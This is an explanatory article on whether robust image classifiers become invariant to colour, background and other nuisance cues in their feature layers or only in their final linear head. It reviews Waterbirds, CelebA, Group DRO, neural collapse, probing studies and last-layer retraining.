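# Where robust image classifiers become invariant to colour and other nuisance cues

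## Nuisance cues, robustness and the two parts of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one category from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's millions of numerical parameters until the network gives the right category for a large set of labelled photographs. The network can learn to use anything that helps it classify those photographs. If most of the waterbirds are standing in front of water, the trained network will often rely on the look of the water as well as the shape of the bird, and it may classify a duck in a forest as a landbird.

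Researchers have found several ways to train classifiers that make fewer mistakes of this sort. When a classifier's answers no longer depend on the background, its inner layers may have discarded information about the background, or they may still carry it while the last step gives it no weight. Researchers can't tell which has happened from its answers alone, so they have to look inside the network, and the methods for doing that are open to dispute.

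### The feature extractor and the head

A neural network computes its answer in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it (the first takes the pixel values), combines them using its own parameters and passes a new list on. These numbers are the layer's activations. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, follow the usual convention and treat the activations just before the final layer as the network's representation of the image, with a linear classifier on top. In symbols:

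f(x) = W φ(x) + b

Here x is the image and φ(x) is the list of activations, called features, that reaches the final layer. The layers that produce the features make up the feature extractor, φ, which many papers call the backbone. The final layer, called the head, consists of W, a table with one row of weights for each class, and b, which holds one constant for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature by its weight in that class's row, adds up the products and adds the class's constant. The class with the highest score, or logit, is the answer. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used in many experiments on this question, φ(x) has 2,048 entries, so a head for two classes has 2 by 2,048 weights and two constants.

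### When colour is a nuisance

A nuisance cue is a property of the input that should not change the label in the task at hand, while a core feature is a property that does determine the label, such as a bird's shape. The same property can be either, depending on the task. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained mostly on red cars that struggles to recognise the same car in blue. Colour is a nuisance cue in that task, but it is some of the best evidence for telling flower species apart or ripe fruit from unripe.

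Two experiments with coloured handwritten digits show when colour information helps a classifier and when it hurts. In the first, the network had to identify both the digit and its colour, a task with 30 classes. An ordinary network scored 71.6%, while the same design with greyscale input scored 24.2% because it could not tell a red 7 from a green one. In the second, the network had to identify only the digit, and each digit had a typical hue with some random spread around it. When the spread was narrow, a network that kept colour information did better than a colour-invariant version of it. Once the spread reached about 48 degrees on the colour wheel, the colour-invariant version did better because colour was mostly noise.

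In a less artificial case, *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained robot-control models on images with randomly altered colours to protect them against odd lighting. The models largely stopped using colour. When the task was to pick up the red ball or the blue one on command, success fell from 78.8% without the alterations to at most 48.8% with them, which is roughly what guessing would give. Invariance to colour is therefore good only where colour is a nuisance.

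### Measuring invariance, layer by layer

A layer is exactly invariant to a change t, such as a recolouring, if its activations for t(x) equal its activations for x for every image x. Trained networks rarely meet that standard, so we need a measure of how invariant a layer is. The raw size of the change in activations is unsuitable because it depends on the scale of the features. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) explains, for its own distance measure, that multiplying every feature by a constant α multiplies the squared distances by α², yet a head with its weights divided by α gives exactly the same scores.

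The remedy is to divide by something in the same units. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, do this for single activations. They feed the network many images, each in several transformed versions, and arrange the values of one activation in a table with a row for each image and a column for each version. The average variance along the rows comes from the transformation, and the average variance down the columns comes from the differences between images. Their measure is the first divided by the second, and they also give a version that uses distances in place of variances. The same idea carries over to a whole layer with activations a(x):

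average size of a(t(x)) − a(x), divided by average size of a(x′) − a(x)

where t changes only the cue and x′ is another image picked at random. A value of 0 means perfect invariance. At 0.1, recolouring a photograph moves the layer a tenth as far as swapping in a different photograph, and above 1 the recolouring has the larger effect.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses a similar ratio to measure how sensitive activations are to changes that leave the label alone. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, also use a similar ratio, which they designed to be separate from accuracy. That separation is essential here because accuracy under recolouring only describes the classifier's final output. A weakness of the ratio is that it averages over every direction in which the activations can move, so a cue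 with a faint trace in the features gets a low value even if the head puts very large weights on that trace.

With the notation above, the two routes to a stable answer come down to one line of algebra. The constant b cancels, and the change in the class scores is

f(t(x)) − f(x) = W [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

If the bracket is zero, the features did not change, which is extractor-level invariance. If the bracket is not zero but multiplying it by W gives zero, the features changed without changing the scores, which is head-level invariance. For example, suppose two features both rise by one unit when the background turns to water, and the row of W for "waterbird" gives one a weight of +1 and the other −1. The two changes cancel, so the waterbird score stays the same even though the features reflect the background.

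With 2,048 features and two classes, the features can move in at least 2,046 independent directions without changing either score, which leaves plenty of room for the head to cancel a cue. Both parts can also contribute to invariance, with the extractor shrinking the cue and the head cancelling what remains.

Researchers often check whether a layer still carries a cue by training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the cue from the layer's frozen activations. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), for example, tracks the accuracy of colour probes from layer to layer. High accuracy shows that the cue can be recovered from that layer, but not that the head uses it.

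### Robust to what?

"Robust" covers several properties that have little to do with one another. All of them depart from standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, which looks for the parameters θ (those of the extractor and the head together) that make the average loss small:

min over θ of the average of L(θ, x, y)

The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label y a low score. The training procedure takes a small batch of images, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

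Networks trained like this are easy to fool on purpose. Someone who knows the parameters can usually find a change to the image, too small for a person to notice, that flips the answer. Adversarial training is a defence against such perturbations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective in the form that became standard:

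min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those that change no pixel value by more than a bound ε. The inner maximum is the attack. Starting at or near the original image, the procedure repeatedly shifts every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, moving the perturbation back into S whenever it falls outside. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. This training gives partial robustness. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. The objective contains only the loss at the output, with no separate term for φ, so it does not determine where invariance arises. Either a stable extractor or a head that cancels the disturbance can satisfy it.

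A classifier is robust to a broken correlation if it still works when a cue that went with the label in training no longer does, as with the duck in the forest. Nobody tampers with the image in this case. A classifier is robust to general shifts if it still works when the images change through, for example, noise, blur or a rotation of all the hues. Lengyel and colleagues describe a hue rotation geometrically, by treating a pixel's red, green and blue values as a point in space and turning it about the grey diagonal. A turn of 120 degrees makes pure red into pure green.

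That example also shows why the first kind of robustness does not guarantee the last. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning red into green changes two colour values by a full unit each, while a typical bound in adversarial training is 8/255, or about 0.03. The rotated image therefore lies far outside S, and the objective does not cover it. The same is true of an image in which a forest has been replaced with a lake.

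Robustness to one general shift also does not guarantee robustness to another. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a network partly to imitate a second network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. The first network kept its accuracy at every angle of hue rotation, while an ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply at some angles. The first network also kept a larger share of its accuracy under heavy JPEG compression, but the ordinary network kept a larger share under heavy pixelation.

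Defences that sound alike can differ widely in the robustness they provide. In experiments by Lengyel and colleagues on a set of 102 flower species, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 66.8% to an average of 13.4% under hue shifts. AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, raised accuracy on the original photographs to 75.5% but reached only 16.0% on the shifted ones. Training with plain random colour changes gave 68.8% and 68.4%, so the network became robust to the kind of change it was trained on. A claim that "robust classifiers" are invariant to some cue should therefore state what they are robust to and whether anyone has checked that this includes the cue.

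### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence on broken correlations comes from two datasets that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set up for the purpose. Waterbirds is a collage. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto new scenes, with ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type got the matching background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes of the four resulting groups. Matched to the original description of the dataset, they are:

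| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images right, but it would get every image in the two small groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, wrong. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough images in these groups to measure accuracy on them. The nuisance cue is an entire scene, with its textures and layout as well as its colours, so a result on Waterbirds is not necessarily about colour.

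CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, so colour is the core feature, and the nuisance cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, under 1%, show blond men. Both datasets are still in regular use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, reports results on each and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

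The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and cue. Under standard training, Sagawa and colleagues found 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. *ProME* (2026) explains that rare groups add so little to the average loss that it barely rises when the model does poorly on them.

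Group-robust training goes after the worst group directly. The best-known method, Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average loss with the largest of the group averages:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average of L(θ, x, y) within g ]

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales its updates by these weights. It requires a group label for every training image, but not for test images.

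Group DRO did not at first improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which stayed at 41.1%. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, including the rare ones, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and there is almost nothing left to reduce in the group with the largest loss. Sagawa and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy only after they stopped the network from fitting so closely, either by strongly penalising large parameters or by ending training early. In their tuned comparison, Group DRO reached 91.4% in the worst group on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, against 63.7% and 47.8% for standard training, and lost between two and four points of average accuracy. The method protects only against the cues that define the groups. Like adversarial training, it acts on the loss at the output and sets no constraint on the features themselves.

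### Why the location matters

Where the invariance sits matters mainly when people use the feature extractor for something other than the original classifier's task. They often do this by freezing φ, discarding the head and training a new head for a new task or on new data, because this takes far less computation than training a whole network.

A fresh head cannot recover a cue that the extractor has removed. But if the extractor kept the cue and the old head cancelled it, replacing the old W removes that protection, and a fresh head trained on data where the cue and label are correlated can pick the cue up again. Deng and colleagues report what looks like such a case on CelebA, where a Group DRO classifier had 86.3% worst-group accuracy with its own head and 40.7% with a fresh head trained on the original biased data. Even a faint remnant of the cue may be enough, since a fresh head can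 give it a large weight.

An extractor that has discarded colour to suit one task cannot support another task that depends on colour. If its features no longer encode colour, no head can use them to distinguish a red ball from an otherwise identical blue one.

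## The view that successive layers remove nuisance cues

Many accounts of image classification describe a network as a series of filters. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and each later layer keeps what helps identify the class and drops some of the rest. On this view, a red car and a blue car produce nearly the same features at the input to the head, which would be extractor-level invariance. Two theoretical arguments and several experiments that follow colour through the layers support this view.

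### The argument from minimal features

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, made the more general of the two arguments. It rests on mutual information. The mutual information of two quantities, I(a; b), is the number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. Let x be the image, y the label, n a cue and z the activations of some layer. The argument needs four definitions:

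- n is a nuisance if I(y; n) = 0, so that it carries no information about the label.
- z is sufficient if I(z; y) = I(x; y), so that the layer has lost nothing that bears on the label.
- z is minimal if I(z; x) is as small as it can be for a sufficient z.
- z is invariant to n if I(z; n) = 0.

For any sufficient z, Achille and Soatto prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

The right-hand side is the information that the layer holds about the image beyond what the label requires. The layer can't hold more information than this about any nuisance. They also prove that there is always some nuisance about which it holds almost this much, and exactly this much when the image fully determines the label. Sufficient features are therefore maximally insensitive to nuisances if and only if they are minimal.

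Suppose the pictures in a set differ only in which of two types of bird they show and which of eight tints the bird has, with all sixteen combinations equally common. The type takes 1 bit to specify and the tint takes 3. A layer that identifies each picture exactly holds 4 bits, 3 of them about the tint. A layer that holds only 1 bit and still gives the type has no room for information about the tint.

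Domb (2026) proves in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* that the minimal representation merges two images exactly when they have the same label probabilities. If colour is irrelevant to the label, a photograph of a duck and a recoloured copy of it would therefore map to the same point.

Sensitivity to nuisances is linked to depth because each layer works only on the output of the layer before it. A layer can lose information about the image but cannot add any, so it cannot hold more information about a nuisance than an earlier layer did. Achille and Soatto conclude that if the last layer is sufficient, it is the least sensitive to nuisances. The difference between two layers is larger when there is a bottleneck between them, such as a drop in the number of activations, or dropout, which switches off activations at random during training. In ResNets, shortcut connections carry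 activations past some of the layers, so the argument applies from block to block.

The weak point is the word "minimal". Standard training rewards a network for getting labels right, which pushes it towards sufficiency, but its loss has no term for the surplus. An objective that does penalise the surplus is

H(y | z) + β I(z; x)

where the first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once z is known, and β sets the price of each bit about the image. Standard training has only a version of the first term. Achille and Soatto argue that its random small batches supply the second indirectly, by limiting how much the weights can store about the training set, which in turn limits what the activations can carry. Their derivation assumes a particular kind of random noise on the weights, and for a network with several layers it gives only an upper limit, which may be far from the true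 value. They add that the initial layers often drop the most information while the final ones let most of what is left through. That is some way from a steady removal that finishes just below the head.

The definition of a nuisance also excludes cues that are informative about the label, which include some of the cases that matter most. For example, the theorem does not apply to the background in the Waterbirds training set.

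Researchers have tried to observe the loss of information directly, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the dispute that followed. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed that training has a short phase in which layers gain information about the label and a longer one in which they lose information about the input. Saxe and colleagues then found no such compression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when the network used ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Gabrié and colleagues found that compression can occur with ReLU if the input mixes relevant and irrelevant information, as it does here. Most of the image classifiers in this debate use ReLU, so they cannot be assumed to compress. Compression is also a poor guide to performance, since according to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications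 in Machine Learning* (2020), networks can do well or badly on new data whether or not they compress.

### Collapse within each class

The other argument starts from measurements. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and kept going long after the networks had fitted almost every training label. They found that the features of images in the same class drew closer and closer to the average for that class. Their measure of this, known as NC1, is

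trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Σ_W describes how the features spread around their class average, and Σ_B describes how the class averages spread around the overall average. C is the number of classes, and † marks a form of inverse that works even for matrices without an ordinary one. The value fell throughout training in all the combinations shown. At the same time, the head's weights lined up with the class averages.

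If this collapse were complete, every training photograph of a landbird would have the same features, whatever the background. No probe or newly trained head could then distinguish forest from lake within a class. The collapse also seems to develop gradually across layers. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites earlier findings that the ratio of within-class to between-class variation shrinks from layer to layer in trained networks.

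In practice the collapse is incomplete. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest features usually vary less within a class than intermediate ones do, but do not converge to a single point. Papyan and colleagues also measured the collapse on the training images and trained without altered copies of them, so the features of a recoloured or new photograph may not fall at the same point. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that the collapse does not extend to images outside the training set. They did not find the collapse within the usual length of training in networks trained in the standard way on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

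NC1 measures variation only along the directions in which the class averages differ. With C classes, there are at most C − 1 such directions, and the pseudoinverse of Σ_B is zero along all the others. For a two-class task such as Waterbirds, NC1 measures the spread of the features only along the line joining the two class averages and misses the other 2,047 directions in a ResNet-50. A background cue could occupy those directions without raising NC1. A head whose weights lined up with the class averages would give that cue no weight, which is head-level invariance. Papyan and colleagues define full collapse more strictly, as Σ_W itself going to zero, and a low NC1 does not establish that.

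Other measures can move in the opposite direction. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that in networks with six hidden layers, NC1 at the last hidden layer fell by two to three orders of magnitude during training, while a topological measure of within-class variation rose. From the third or fourth layer onwards, this rise was larger in deeper layers.

### Colour before and after training

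Neither argument settles what a trained network does with colour, so we need experiments. The most carefully controlled is by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?* They drew the images themselves, so they knew exactly which properties were correlated with the label. Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. They made 100 versions of every combination, with the shape at a random position and angle, giving 100,000 images.

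They trained AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and ResNet-50 to name either the shape, the texture or the colour in an image. Each network learned seven classes of its target property from 3,430 images. The three properties were independent in these images, so the other two were nuisance cues in Achille and Soatto's strict sense. The validation images contained values of these cues that were absent from training, so a network that learned to recognise colours on some shapes had to recognise them on others.

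Hermann and Lampinen then froze each network and trained linear probes on its upper layers to predict all three properties. Random guessing would give 14.3% accuracy. They also ran the same probes on untrained networks with random weights, which is the most valuable comparison in the experiment.

Colour was the easiest property to read from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Probes recovered it perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and from ResNet-50. Layers with random weights already pass colour on, so a network does not have to learn to represent it.

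Training on one property made that property easier to decode, unless the probe's accuracy was already at its ceiling. It made the other two harder to decode than in the untrained network, but the probe's accuracy on them stayed above chance. This happened in both networks, and again on a second dataset in which small letters form the outline of a large one. In AlexNet, the irrelevant properties also became harder to decode from one upper layer to the next, as the view predicts.

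That gradient is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy for every property also fell through the fully connected layers of the untrained AlexNet. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to 29 units each for the Trifeature experiments, so there was a bottleneck before training began. The effect of training is the difference between trained and untrained networks at the same layer. ResNet-50 shows such a difference in its final features, which are far wider, so narrow layers cannot be the whole explanation.

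Two further experiments complicate the idea that layers remove what is irrelevant. In the first, shape and colour each determined the label perfectly, so a network could use either. Colour remained almost perfectly readable in AlexNet, while shape became harder to read from two of the three upper layers than before training. This fits the argument about minimal features, since a network needs only one of two redundant properties. But the network preserved the property that was easier to read before training. If colour later stops predicting the label, the network will have suppressed shape when it needs it.

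In the second, one property always determined the label and another correlated with it to varying degrees. The probes found about the same suppression of the second property at most levels of correlation. But when the two properties matched 90% of the time, the second was slightly easier to decode than in the untrained network. Standard training may therefore fail to suppress a cue that nearly always accompanies the label, as the background does in Waterbirds.

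Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits that contained a simple property and a complicated one. A probe could read the simple property fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label. It could read the complicated one reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The networks therefore seem to lose some information but keep simple properties, and colour is among the simplest visual properties.

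### Ranking colour changes, layer by layer

Photographs are messier than coloured shapes. Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, used about 86,000 of them from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, together with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks that had already learned to classify it. They made two altered copies of each photograph, for instance with different shifts in hue, and trained a linear probe to tell which copy had the larger value. Guessing gives 50%. The probe received the activations of all the layers, averaged over the positions in the image. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw pixels. The accuracies on photographs that the probe had not seen were:

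| Alteration | Raw pixels | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 65.0% | 71.6% | 66.0% |
| Saturation | 98.9% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| Contrast | 62.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Brightness | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |

The networks clearly carry these properties somewhere. To find out where, Yan and Huang looked at the weights in the probe and found that it relied mostly on early layers, though somewhat later ones counted for more with contrast. They then trained separate probes on six successive blocks of ResNet-18. Hue was the only colour property in this test:

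| ResNet-18 block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, new photographs | 77.5% | 76.6% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Hue, the probe's training photographs | 75.1% | 77.6% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 82.5% | 82.1% |

The upper row shows colour fading with depth more clearly than any other result in these experiments. Yan and Huang interpret this as a sign that the network normalises away changes in colour, and they found a similar decline in the later blocks for zoom and aspect ratio.

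The lower row suggests that the probe overfitted, because it got better at ranking its own training photographs while it got worse at ranking new ones. Later blocks have more channels, so the probe has more weights with which to memorise the training photographs. Some of the decline may therefore come from the probe and not from the network.

Two comparisons between the tables support this suspicion. The probe on the first block alone reached 77.5%, but the probe on all layers, including that block, reached only 71.6%. Adding inputs cannot remove information about hue, so the lower score must come from the way the probe learned. A probe on the raw pixels reached only 65.0%, even though the pixels contain all the colour information. The last block tested scored slightly higher, at 65.8%, so its score cannot show that most of the information about hue has gone.

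Yan and Huang acknowledge that a more powerful probe might recover the alterations from deep layers. They offer two explanations for ResNet-50's lower scores, which their experiment does not distinguish: the larger network may be better at normalising colour changes, or the probe may have had too many inputs.

Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, measured sensitivity to colour without using probes. They gave VGG-19, a 19-layer network, thousands of photographs in colour and in greyscale, and took the difference in each unit's average activation between the two versions as its sensitivity to colour. They also measured how strongly each colour-sensitive unit favoured particular classes. Average sensitivity to colour fell with depth while class preference rose, and they drew similar conclusions from AlexNet.

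Engilberge and colleagues also found that about 7.1% of the units in every layer counted as sensitive to colour. This constant percentage is not evidence for either view, because the cut-off was set separately for each layer. A unit counted if its sensitivity was more than two standard deviations for its own layer, and that rule will pick out a similar share of units in almost any layer. The falling average has the opposite problem, because it depends on the scale of each layer's activations, which they did not divide out. They also averaged over all the photographs before comparing, so a unit whose activation rises with colour in some images and falls in others can appear insensitive to it.

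Their individual examples are perhaps more informative. A unit in the last convolutional layer responded to yellow and mainly to buses, and a unit in the first fully connected layer responded to particular hues across many classes. Colour helps to recognise a yellow bus, so training on ordinary photographs can favour keeping some colour information. A single average over all units therefore mixes sensitivity to useful colour with sensitivity to nuisance colour.

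### Cues that become clearer before they fade

Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, found that probe accuracy for nuisance cues did not fall from the first layer on, as it would if each layer removed a little of every cue. They studied an online game in which the player sees a small flock of birds and indicates which way the central one is pointing. The direction of the surrounding birds and the layout of the flock are nuisance cues. They fitted a separate seven-layer network, joined to a model of reaction times, to the responses of each of 75 players.

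Linear probes could barely decode the central bird's direction from the first layer (27% accuracy, against 25% for guessing), but decoded it almost perfectly from the fourth. Accuracy for the surrounding birds and the layout also started low, rose in the middle layers and then fell. The flock's position kept getting easier to decode until the second-to-last layer, and none of these cues disappeared.

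The rise is consistent with the rule that processing cannot create information. The pixels already contain the direction of every bird, but a linear probe cannot use that information until the early layers transform it. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on how a layer encodes a cue as well as how much information about the cue it retains, so a later fall in accuracy can also come from a change in encoding.

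Jaffe and colleagues also tested whether suppressing the cue explains behaviour. Players tend to make more mistakes when the surrounding birds point a different way from the central one, and the fitted networks reproduced this. If the networks avoided these mistakes by removing the cue, networks that retained less of it should have made fewer. The researchers found no such relationship, with one exception among all the layers and measures they tested. Networks did make fewer of these mistakes when the directions in activation space that encoded the central bird were closer to perpendicular to those that encoded the surrounding birds.

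They then trained 75 more networks of the same design only to give the right answer. These networks were no less accurate when the surrounding birds pointed the wrong way. Yet in the last two convolutional layers, probes read the direction of those birds about as well as they did in the networks that made the mistakes. The networks' answers were insensitive to a cue that their later layers still carried. This fits poorly with the view that successive layers remove nuisance cues, although the cue was not colour and none of the training was designed for robustness.

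### Stability during training

The experiments described so far compare layers in a trained network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, followed the layers of a ResNet-18 through standard training. At intervals they gave it clean photographs and copies with noise, blur and similar damage, and measured how similar the two sets of activations were. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which images lie close to one another in each set of activations.

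Standard training made the shallow layers less stable and did not make the deep ones steadily more stable. In the first layers, the similarity fell as training went on, and it fell more steeply for heavier damage. It should have grown if training taught the network to filter out disturbances from the first layer up. In the deeper stages, the similarity fluctuated without a clear trend. A second measure, an estimate of shared information, also fell in the early layers and stayed flat in the last stage.

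Yang and colleagues froze the shallow layers of a ResNet-50 early in training and kept training the rest. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of damaged ImageNet photographs, was 42.5%, against 39.2% for ordinary training. Resetting the shallow layers to an earlier state partway through training gave 43.1%. On ResNet-18, freezing helped at every point they tried between epoch 0 and epoch 40, and helped slightly more when done earlier. At epoch 0 the shallow layers haven't learned anything yet, so part of their early stability may be a property of untrained layers.

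One result from the same work favours the removal view, and it is the only layer-by-layer evidence here from networks trained for robustness. Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three others, trained with AugMix, Mixup (which blends pairs of images) and a recipe called TVR-V2. At several depths, they trained linear probes to predict the class and measured how much accuracy the probes lost on damaged images. All three methods reduced this drop in accuracy substantially in deep layers and hardly at all in shallow ones. The improvement was therefore already present in the deep part of the extractor, before the head.

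These probes predicted the class, however, not the damage. Their smaller loss of accuracy shows that the class can still be read from the features of a noisy image, but those features may also encode the presence of noise, in directions that do not interfere with the class. Yang and colleagues did not test hue or background, so the result does not extend to either, and they describe their explanation as most applicable to low-level damage.

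The evidence that successive layers remove colour comes from networks with standard training, and it shows only a partial loss. A linear probe decodes irrelevant colour less accurately after training, and usually less accurately in deeper layers, but it still performs above chance in the upper layers that Hermann and Lampinen tested. Even chance performance would not have proved that colour was absent, because a probe can miss information that another method would find. None of these experiments measured colour in a classifier trained to withstand colour changes, and none included adversarially trained networks, whose objective might shape the layers differently.

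## The view that the features keep the cue and the head ignores it

The opposing view is that a robust classifier's features still contain the nuisance cue, and the invariance arises in the head. Robustness when the correlation between the cue and the label breaks would then depend mainly on the head's weights.

### How much a linear head can ignore

A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so a change that raises every score by the same amount has no effect. What matters is the difference between the scores of any two classes i and j:

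(w_i − w_j) · φ(x) + b_i − b_j

Here w_i is the row of weights for class i. If a cue changes the features by Δ, the difference between the scores for classes i and j changes by (w_i − w_j) · Δ. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, we can build every difference between two rows from the 999 differences we get by subtracting the first row from each later one, so the differences span at most 999 dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which leaves at least 1,049 dimensions in which a cue can vary without affecting the answer. With two classes there is only one difference, and 2,047 dimensions remain.

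Training also gives the network no direct reason to clear a cue out of those dimensions. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on differences between scores too. The direction in which a change in the features would raise this loss fastest is

Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Both sets of numbers add up to 1, so the coefficients add up to 0, and the sum is a combination of differences between rows. It has no component in the other 1,049 dimensions. A cue there may still fade as a side effect, because each update changes parameters that many features share, and because the head's own weights change during training.

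The count shows that the features have room for a cue the head ignores, but it doesn't show that the cue lies there. If a cue moved the features in a random direction, on average about half of the squared length of that movement would lie in the 999 dimensions that affect a 1,000-class answer. For a two-class head, the share would be 1 in 2,048. But the direction of a cue that predicts the label is not random relative to the head, since standard training favours putting weight on anything predictive. Only experiments can show whether a head ignores the background in Waterbirds.

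### Bird and background in the same features

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds, starting each time from a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet. The background matched the type of bird in half of the training images in one version, in 95% in another and in all of them in a third. A fourth network saw only birds on plain grey. The researchers tested all four on ordinary test images and on the same birds against grey. The worst-group accuracies were:

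| Training images | Birds with backgrounds | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row trained on no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with the backgrounds present and 94.0% with them removed, almost as good as the network that trained on grey alone. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds often had more influence on its predictions.

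The same comparison proves that information about the background reached the features. The head receives only φ(x), so if a network classifies a bird correctly on a grey background but wrongly in a forest, φ(x) must have changed with the background.

As the last row shows, a network may not ignore a cue even when training gave it no reason to use it. The network trained on grey could not have learned to associate scenery with a label, yet unfamiliar scenery still cut its worst-group accuracy by 20 points.

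The pattern also held when the task was to name the type of background and the bird was the nuisance cue. A network trained on perfectly matched images scored 36.1% in the worst group on ordinary images, but 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared the class scores for each full image with the scores for its bird alone and its background alone. The score for the full image was close to the sum of the other two. This suggests that the network processes bird and background almost independently and that the head adds up the results. Suppose a duck adds 3 points to the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" and a forest subtracts 4, so the network gets the image wrong. If new weights in the head reduce the forest's effect to subtracting 1 point, the network gets the image right, although the features have not changed and the background still affects the scores.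 The head can therefore give a stable answer without ignoring a cue completely.

### Deep feature reweighting

If the trouble lies in the weights, replacing the head should be enough to fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a procedure that they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the standard way. This step needs no information about the groups.
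2. Discard the head and freeze the feature extractor.
3. Collect a small set of images in which every group is equally common. The researchers took these from validation data that the extractor had not trained on. They kept every image in the smallest group and drew the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Run these images through the extractor and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
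5. Train a fresh head on the result. Repeat with ten random draws and average the weights.

The fresh head minimises

average of L(W φ(x) + b, y) + μ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the balanced images, the background says nothing about the type of bird. Weight on the background no longer reduces the loss, and the penalty pushes useless weights to exactly zero. It matters because Waterbirds supplies only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%, about five points lower than with it.

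The results, in per cent, were:

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Same extractor, fresh head | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

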